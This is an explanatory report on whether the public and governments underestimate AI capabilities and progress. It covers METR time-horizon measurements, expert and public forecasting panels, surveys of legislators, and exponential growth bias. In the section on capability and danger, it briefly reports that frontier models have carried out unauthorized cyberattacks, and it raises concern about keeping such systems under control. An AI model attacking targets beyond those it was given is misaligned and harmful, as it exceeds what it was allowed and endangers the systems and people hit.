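# Underestimation of AI by the Public and Governments, and How Researchers' Warnings Reach Legislators

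## What would it mean to underestimate AI?

Underestimating artificial intelligence (AI) means believing it can do less than it already can, or predicting that it will do less by a given date than it turns out to do. Since 2023, some AI researchers have argued that the public and governments make both mistakes. They have made this argument to legislators in testimony, open letters and private meetings. Other researchers think the warnings go further than the evidence supports. Legislators have to judge between them, but few have the training or access to test the systems themselves.

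Suppose a legislator knows AI from a free chatbot, which has drafted a speech for her and which she has caught inventing a fact. Then a researcher who trains frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, tells her that these systems may soon do most AI research themselves and that nobody knows how to keep them under control. Her own experience helps her judge this less than she might think, because most everyday requests are too easy to separate a strong model from a stronger one. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the strongest model that the AI company Anthropic sold in late 2026 and judged it not appreciably better for most household uses than the company's default model, Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the strongest systems are not on sale at all. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez mentions three internal Anthropic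 models that outperform anything the public has used. The legislator can't try such models herself, so she has to rely on the word of the researcher, who may have worked with them.

### Capability, pace and danger

His warning mixes three judgements that a listener can get right or wrong independently: what AI can do now, how fast it is improving, and how dangerous it is.

Ajeya Cotra knew what AI models could do in early 2026 but underestimated how fast they would improve. She publishes forecasts of AI progress and works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In January 2026, the best model on METR's software tasks succeeded about half the time at work that takes a human engineer about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that she expected this task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th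 percentiles. By early March, METR had estimated it at about 12 hours for a newer model, and she called her forecasts "much too conservative".

People can also overestimate what AI can do now, even if they may be right about the trend. For example, someone might read on a chart that AI can handle 16-hour tasks and wrongly conclude that it can do any two days of office work. The tasks on that chart come almost entirely from software and neighbouring fields.

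A correct view of an AI's abilities does not settle how dangerous it is either. A security engineer might know precisely how well a model finds flaws in computer systems and still wrongly assume that it will attack only the targets it was given. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report on the debate in Congress, notes that frontier models have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, rates one ability highly but is not very alarmed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he grants that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors" but denies that this is evidence of an important step towards broad superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

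Fear of AI is poor evidence that a person thinks it is highly capable. According to AP's summary, the legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 asked lawmakers to protect children and keep electricity costs from surging, among other things. A voter can worry about both while thinking AI systems are not very capable. She may even fear AI because she thinks it is incompetent and expects employers and hospitals to rely on it anyway. A poll in which 64% of Americans say AI is developing "too fast" therefore doesn't show how capable they think it is.

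The word "underestimation" fits AI's current capabilities and pace of progress, because beliefs about both can be checked against a record. It fits AI's danger less well. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about how much risk to accept, and some of the disputed harms would leave no one alive to check the forecast.

### What an estimate can be checked against

The most common measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks rank models well enough. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to figures Zvi gave in mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But a score of 61 means nothing to someone outside the field. Scores on a fixed test also tend to follow an S-shaped curve and flatten near the top, so a plateau may show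 only that models already answer nearly all the questions correctly.

METR devised a more intelligible unit, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times it uses experts' estimates. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

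p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half. Setting it to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* divided by 4^(1/β), which is always shorter. With *β* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks that it completes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The person in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project, and a new hire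 takes longer.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates in round numbers:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last row is much less certain than the others. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could help establish its upper limit. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". On 20 November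 it published results from a revised suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as both rapidly improving and harder to measure.

Errors in the human times affect the chart's horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Raising the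 horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the chart shows the two steps as equal.

Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group, and that in the tasks a computer marks the answer, nobody else is involved and mistakes seldom have consequences. METR concedes much of this about the tasks. When it looked at other fields, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs, it found similar growth but very different levels. The chart is decent evidence that AI has improved quickly at well-defined technical work, but a legislator cannot use it to work out what share of her constituents' jobs a model could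 do.

A third check is to compare past forecasts with what happened, and they have missed in both directions. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration before they examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times. In the other direction, *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, predicted that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can complete inside AI companies by more than a hundredfold, though its forecasters had warned of a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones.

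### Where AI stands in late 2026

Two years ago, according to AP, people knew AI mainly as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. Frontier models now solve long technical problems with little supervision and write much of the code at the companies that build them. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics and controlled robots on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. In late November, Zvi reported a far larger claim, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Other mathematicians still need to scrutinize the result and confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis.

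The finding most relevant to the pace of AI progress concerns AI's role in building its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

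Even so, the assessment changed the minds of people who follow the subject closely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster too. He became only moderately more inclined to expect a runaway process ending in superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow it.

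The same models fail at tasks that competent researchers do routinely. In METR's November tests, they had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Yet METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In an earlier METR experiment, agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) tried to speed up the training of a small language model for which volunteers had already set dozens of speed records. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, and that the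 two best gained about 1 and 1.5 percent while two older ones made no real progress.

The gap between tests and ordinary work is wider still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and comparable data from Google show how agents perform on tasks that employees actually give them. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends would imply tasks more than thirty times as long. Part of the gap depends on whose time is used to measure the tasks, because an expert who knows the code finishes in minutes what takes METR's contractors hours. Naam also finds slower growth between June and October than the forecasts predicted, which this difference in measurement explains less easily.

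Progress is uneven in other ways. In *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in several respects. He considers the prose of all these systems remarkably bad, and thinks they are little more persuasive than they were at the start of the year. Effects on the wider economy have been slow to appear. Zvi reports that purchases AI agents make for consumers grew eightyfold in three months, but from such a small base that the total does not yet matter. A legislator who looks for AI in the shops and offices of her district could easily miss what it does in a mathematics department.

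### Who judges a warning in a legislature

Legislators judge a researcher's warning with help from staffers, the employees who gather information, screen meeting requests and draft positions. A researcher who asks to meet a legislator will often meet a staffer instead, and a staffer who handles technology may be more helpful than a hurried legislator. Much of the detailed work happens in committees, small groups of legislators that each cover a subject such as banking or science. A committee can hold a hearing, a formal session in which invited witnesses testify on the record. Legislators and staffers also attend briefings, which are informal and often private. Party leaders have a large say in which proposals get a vote.

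In the US House of Representatives and Senate, the majority party chairs the committees, and each chair largely decides which hearings take place and which bills advance. Any member may introduce a bill, as Senator Bernie Sanders has done with a permanent ban on superintelligence, but it normally won't advance without the support of the committee chair and the chamber's leaders. Democrats take control of both chambers in 2027, so the people researchers most need to convince are about to change. AP reports that senators have not decided whether to create a new committee to consolidate work on AI.

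In the UK, ministers sit in Parliament and normally come from the party with a majority in the House of Commons. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and party managers called whips press members to vote with their side. Select committees in the Commons and the House of Lords question witnesses and publish reports, and the government is expected to reply. They do not amend bills; in the Commons, a separate committee set up for each bill usually does that. So even if a select committee fully accepts a researcher's warning, it still has to persuade a minister before any law follows.

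## Do the public and officials underestimate AI?

Forecasts that include a number and a date make it easiest to tell whether people expect too little of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has collected such forecasts since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute counts 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy among the experts. The 60 superforecasters are called that because they predicted unusually well in earlier tournaments on geopolitics. The public group has about 1,400 Americans. Not everyone answers every time. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in one round.

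### What the public expected

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panelists about METR's software tasks. They had to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, and the year in which a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers:

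| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year a model reaches 80% success on 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A record for the year can only go up, so the public's median forecast for all of 2026 was already too low before the survey closed. The experts' median forecast was 18 minutes above the new record, with more than seven months of the year left. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the experts' median is probably too low as well, although METR has also changed its tasks, which makes the final comparison less exact. Panelists who answered in the last three days of the survey may have seen the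 Mythos result, which would have raised the medians.

All three groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it had been improving. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and METR describes the 80% trend as very similar. There are 255 days between the opening of the survey and the end of the year, so the old rate would have given

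1.5 × 2^(255/131) ≈ 5.8 hours.

The experts' 3.4 hours implies a doubling every 216 days, and the public's 3 hours a doubling every 255. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, and one strong model is weak evidence about the rate, because progress on this chart comes in jumps. But the public's second answer would require a very abrupt slowdown. In its median forecasts, the horizon doubles in eight months and then takes about eleven years to go from 3 hours to 8, which is less than one and a half doublings. At METR's rate, a model that starts from the Mythos result would cover the same distance in six months. Medians from separate questions don't have to match any one person's view, but it's hard to think of a consistent view that would produce these two.

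The Forecasting Research Institute found this gap between the public and the experts on most of the panel's other questions too. Over the first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%, and the two were statistically indistinguishable in the rest. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The experts expect self-driving cars to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by then, and the public expects 12%.

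Most of those forecasts can't be checked for years, so the lower ones aren't yet known to be wrong. An exception is the forecast about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Among the experts, 23% predicted that AI would saturate it by the end of 2030, compared with only 6% of the public. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Epoch declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of it. The experts did better than the public, but more than three quarters of them were also wrong.

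The public also changed its mind less. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. In nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, even though METR's time horizons grew several times over in that period.

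The panel's public group is probably better informed than the public at large. Most of its members had been especially engaged in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for the habit of answering long surveys about the future, so a random adult might well do worse. There is little independent evidence to check this against. The public-opinion chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, also compares Americans with experts, but it draws partly on LEAP. In a national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), conducted in March 2026, a slight majority of American adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People's memories of their own expectations are unreliable, but the poll at least uses a separate sample.

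### Experts have erred in the same direction

Specialists' forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been wrong too, so the public's underestimation of AI isn't simply ignorance of what specialists know. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

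This example is less impressive because the test is so small. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so each is worth nearly seven percentage points. The experts had in effect predicted two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that some model could solve. The experts' prediction was still too low, but a few lucky answers could change the margin.

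Older forecasts also underestimated AI progress, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on one small test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in a tournament on long-term risks. Both groups underestimated progress on three widely used benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions and the comprehension of long texts. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). A single surprise proves little, since events with a probability of 8.6% should happen now and then, but repeated surprises in the same direction suggest a bias.

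Even METR's staff, who measure time horizons, have been unsure how far these would rise. A comment on the prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* describes an informal poll of them. Twelve gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Cotra's forecast for the same date was similar, but she abandoned it within two months.

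It is much less clear whether experts also underestimate how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will arrive. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Under the institute's demanding definition, the system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. Forecasters who use a less demanding definition will give earlier dates even if they expect the same technical progress.

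*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that forecasters have historically placed AGI some 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. It leaves open whether the shorter timelines of recent years are a response to evidence or a continuation of this habit. The panel's forecast of 2050 is 24 years from the date of the survey, just inside that range. According to the review, one advantage of LEAP is that it surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can distinguish forecasts that change in response to evidence from those that merely drift.

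The institute first reported that the panel's average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. But it had asked experts to predict what share of panelists would later say that reality most resembled that scenario, not how likely the scenario was. The institute reworded its report after critics pointed this out. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the slow scenario contains things that may not happen by 2030, such as a capable household robot. The survey gave experts no way to answer that all three scenarios go too far.

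A legislator who replaced her own guess with the average expert's would therefore usually move in the right direction, though her estimates for technical benchmarks would often still be too low. Nobody can say yet whether this holds for jobs, medicine and the wider economy, because the dates those forecasts cover haven't arrived.

### What officials have told pollsters

No comparable panel exists for officials. The best early evidence is in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which reports surveys of elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and in May and June 2023. About 500 officials took part each time, first before ChatGPT's release and then after it. Asked about the effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, 83% expected more surveillance and 62% expected a benefit to American innovation.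 While 38% expected AI to make the national economy grow, 24% expected AI to make it shrink, 16% expected no effect and 22% didn't know.

It is hard to tell from these answers how capable the officials thought AI would become. An official who expects 48 million people to lose their jobs and one who expects minor job losses would both choose "decrease" when asked about jobs. Only the 16% who foresaw no effect on the economy over 25 years appear to have expected little of AI, and even they might have thought that gains and losses would cancel out. The survey does measure the officials' mood and confidence. In 2022 they were evenly divided on whether AI's overall effect by 2100 would be good or bad. A year later, 55% thought it would be bad and 22% thought it would be good. 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed.

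British MPs gave similar answers at about the same time. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by the polling company YouGov, 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society.

Newer surveys cover policy but don't fill the gap. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* analyses the answers of 129 state legislators in 44 US states, but it studies how AI policy becomes partisan. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports on an anonymous poll from March 2026, which 40 members of Ohio's legislature answered, fewer than a third of the total. Most used AI in their work and believed it made them more efficient, but they were unsure who should regulate it and how. That fits poorly with the idea that politicians have never used AI, though members who use it may have been the most likely to answer.

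The most recent survey is the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The think tank launched it on 30 April, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and presents it as a study of how respondents see the risks, opportunities and urgency of AI. The respondents are specialists who had just had a striking reminder of what AI can do, so their answers are a poor guide to what an ordinary legislator believes.

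The figure campaigners quote most often comes from private conversations. ControlAI, an organisation that wants governments to regulate the most advanced AI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. They typically used ChatGPT or a similar tool occasionally for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff were slightly more familiar with AI.

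This is one campaigner's impression. García Martínez didn't test the parliamentarians she met or define "somewhat familiar", and her employer has an interest in concluding that lawmakers need briefings. The parliamentarians who agreed to see her weren't a random sample, and the direction of the bias is unclear, because some came out of interest in the subject and others perhaps because they knew nothing about it. The conversations also took place before most of the progress described in the previous section. Still, the number is plausible. It is consistent with what MPs said about themselves in 2023, and the occasional user she describes would have trouble telling a strong model from a stronger one.

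People who know little about AI can expect too much of it as easily as too little, so low familiarity doesn't show that they underestimate it. García Martínez reports at least one clear case of someone underestimating what AI could already do. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She calls that view relatively common among the people she met, but she kept no count, so it can't be compared with the panel's numbers.

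### Scoring Congress with language models

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on a forum for AI researchers and enthusiasts, assesses the views of every member of the US Congress from their public statements. In the project, which cost about $300, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI and collected quotations. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then used the statements to score each member on how seriously they take AGI, how much they fear for humanity's survival, and how much they focus on competition with China.

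By this measure, roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, less than 4% of Congress. They included Senators Bernie Sanders, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, and there was no obvious difference between the parties. About a third of the group seemed to care mainly about losing a race to China. Two of the most worried members have relevant technical backgrounds. Representative Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, and Representative Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science. Claude found no substantial quotation about AI from 151 members.

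The quotations are the most trustworthy part. Anyone can check them against the source, and the author found few errors after checking every quotation in the post and many others. But these checks can't reveal statements that Claude missed, such as a remark in a local radio interview or in a hearing whose transcript is hard to search. Nobody repeated the search with another model to see whether it would find the same statements.

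The scores are less reliable. GPT-4o assigns probabilities to several possible scores for each member, and the author averaged those scores, weighted by probability. If the model put a probability of 0.7 on a score of 90 and 0.3 on a score of 30, the member got 72. Averaging reduces the randomness of any single answer, but it wouldn't correct a misreading that the model makes every time, for example if it took routine talk of an "AI race" as a sign that the speaker expects AGI. The author found the scores he spot-checked reasonable, but he calls the values noisy. A stronger test would be to have two people score a random sample of members without seeing GPT-4o's numbers, and then compare all three sets of scores. Until someone does that, the list of 20 is more useful than the ranking, though even the list has weak entries. The author says he included Representative Jill Tokuda based on very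 limited statements.

Silence is the hardest thing to interpret, because a member who has never mentioned AGI may think it's fantasy, may think it's five years away but that talking about it won't win votes, or may just work on other issues, such as agriculture. One commenter, who had recently started working in politics, warned that what members say in public differs from what they believe, and recommended comparing their statements with their votes. The database counts the members who had chosen to talk about AGI, so it doesn't show whether the other 500 or so expected it.

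The earlier search is also dated. By September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models. A new search would presumably find far more statements, but they would be no easier to interpret as forecasts. For example, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", which is a view about AI's danger rather than its capability.

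### People who expect too much

Some of the most confident predictions about AI have been too high. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which by any ordinary reading it didn't. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That forecast has a year to run, but AI systems are still bad at judging philosophical arguments and designing useful tests, so they don't yet meet it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the great majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. A legislator who relied on Musk's prediction in 2024 would have been further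 off than one who relied on the median expert's.

Specialists who expect rapid progress also misjudge its pace. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, took part in a contest to predict how AI would develop during 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that some of the group's forecasters expected more progress than occurred on two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, and RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks. Progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was faster than the combined forecast of all participants. Public interest in AI grew more slowly than participants had predicted.

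Forecasters have historically placed AGI 15 to 25 years away. Each time those years passed without AGI, they moved the date later, so the earlier forecasts had overestimated AI progress. Recent revisions have tended to move the date earlier. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) slightly shortened the group's timelines.

Members of the public sometimes expect AGI sooner than experts do. A British poll by the consultancy Public First found that respondents on average expected human-level AGI between 2030 and 2039, well before 2050, the median forecast of LEAP's experts. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the poll's "human level" could mean something far less demanding than LEAP's definition. In the same research, 63% thought AI would be at least as accurate as a human at judging a person's age from their face. They may well be right,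 and their answer shows that they credit AI with some ability. LEAP's public group expected three companies with at most five employees to reach valuations of $10 billion by 2031, a year earlier than its experts did.

People may also credit AI with qualities that it doesn't have. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how likely it was that some AI system could already feel or perceive anything. The median answer was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The averages were 12% and 16%, because a minority in each group thought it quite likely. The two groups' forecasts for later years didn't differ significantly. Nobody knows how to check these answers, so the difference doesn't show that either group is wrong. But the public also gave a higher chance that AI would never have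 subjective experience, with a median of 25% compared with the researchers' 10%. Most of the public believed that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge. If the researchers are right that it wouldn't, people who believe this and doubt that machines can feel will underestimate AI in those jobs.

Evidence that officials believe the industry too readily is mostly anecdotal. One parliamentarian assured García Martínez that if a company were developing an AI system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. Several others told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI. Officials can also defer to people who warn about the risks. She found it far more effective to show lawmakers a statement on extinction risk signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies than to make the claim herself, and a third of those she met later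 supported her organisation's campaign. The argument may have persuaded some of them, but a person who knows little about AI and has 45 minutes to decide has to rely heavily on who signed the statement.

Many voters also fear AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico survey in which 63% of Americans said AI could destroy humanity one day. "One day" has no date, so someone could give that answer and still forecast that AI won't manage a day's programming until 2037.

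### Inferring what legislators expect

The claim that legislators underestimate the pace of AI is an extrapolation from the public's forecasts, which were too low on the few questions whose answers are now known. Legislators say they feel uninformed, and those whom campaigners have met seem to use AI much as their constituents do, so it's reasonable to guess that their forecasts would be similar. But their forecasts could also differ from the public's, because legislators meet lobbyists who describe AI as transformative, some sit on committees that have heard from the people who build it, and a few, like Foster, know the subject better than most of those who brief them.

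None of the surveys of officials described here collected forecasts that could later be checked. The Ohio poll could easily do this, since it is anonymous and recurring, and its organisers had room for six questions about AI. They could ask members and their staff for the longest programming task that AI will complete reliably by the end of next year, measured in hours of a skilled person's time. Anonymity would help, because a legislator who gives her honest estimate in public may be asked why she hasn't acted on it.

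## Why do people misjudge how fast AI improves?

In the spring of 2026, the median American on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI would not reliably complete eight-hour software tasks until 2037. The most popular explanation for answers like this is that people are bad at imagining compound growth. Psychologists have good evidence of this, but nearly all of it comes from studies of abstract numbers, loans and epidemics. Other explanations have little to do with arithmetic. People may judge AI by the weak systems they have used, see the strongest ones late, or have learned to distrust anyone who makes large claims about technology.

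### Growth that multiplies

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to forecast a quantity that grows by multiplying as if it grew by equal steps. Suppose the best model's time horizon has just risen from 1 hour to 2 hours in four months. Someone who thinks in equal steps adds an hour every four months, and expects 5 hours in a year and 8 hours in two. Someone who thinks in doublings expects 16 hours in a year and 128 in two. Their forecasts for four months from now are only an hour apart, at 3 and 4 hours, so checking then would hardly show who is right.

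In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. They showed people the start of a series that multiplied by about 2.7 every year and asked them to extend it to 1979, its tenth year. The correct value was about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half of that, and two thirds gave less than a tenth.

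Their answers didn't follow a perfectly straight line. As Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the earlier result, people who see a series of the form y = e^(bx) continue it roughly as

y = α e^(βbx)

with α at 1 or slightly above and β usually below 0.2. At β = 0.2, someone who sees a quantity multiply by 2.7 at every step extends it as if it multiplied by about 1.2. As their title announces, Wagenaar and Timmers found that extra data points don't help. A legislator might therefore learn no more about the pace of AI from a chart with thirty models than from one with ten. Turning the series upside down does help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made much smaller errors when the numbers fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of those who saw them as figures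 extended them correctly.

The bias also appears in household finances. In the 1970s and 1980s, interviewers asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone who answers $1,200 may say 20%. The true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower pays the debt down every month and on average owes only a little over half of the $1,000. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with more of the bias borrowed more and saved less, even after controlling for many other characteristics. According to *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2015), these households also had lower net worth, but no more long-term debt relative to their income. These are correlations, so a trait the surveys didn't measure could explain both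 the bad guesses and the low savings.

The coronavirus pandemic let researchers test the bias on growth that was in the news daily. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, underestimating the growth by 45.7%. In a second experiment, a three-sentence warning about the mistake, which included the doubling time, partly corrected it. In a third, everyone knew that cases doubled every three days, and participants who had to work towards a 15-day forecast in three-day steps gave forecasts 173% higher than people who went straight to day 15.

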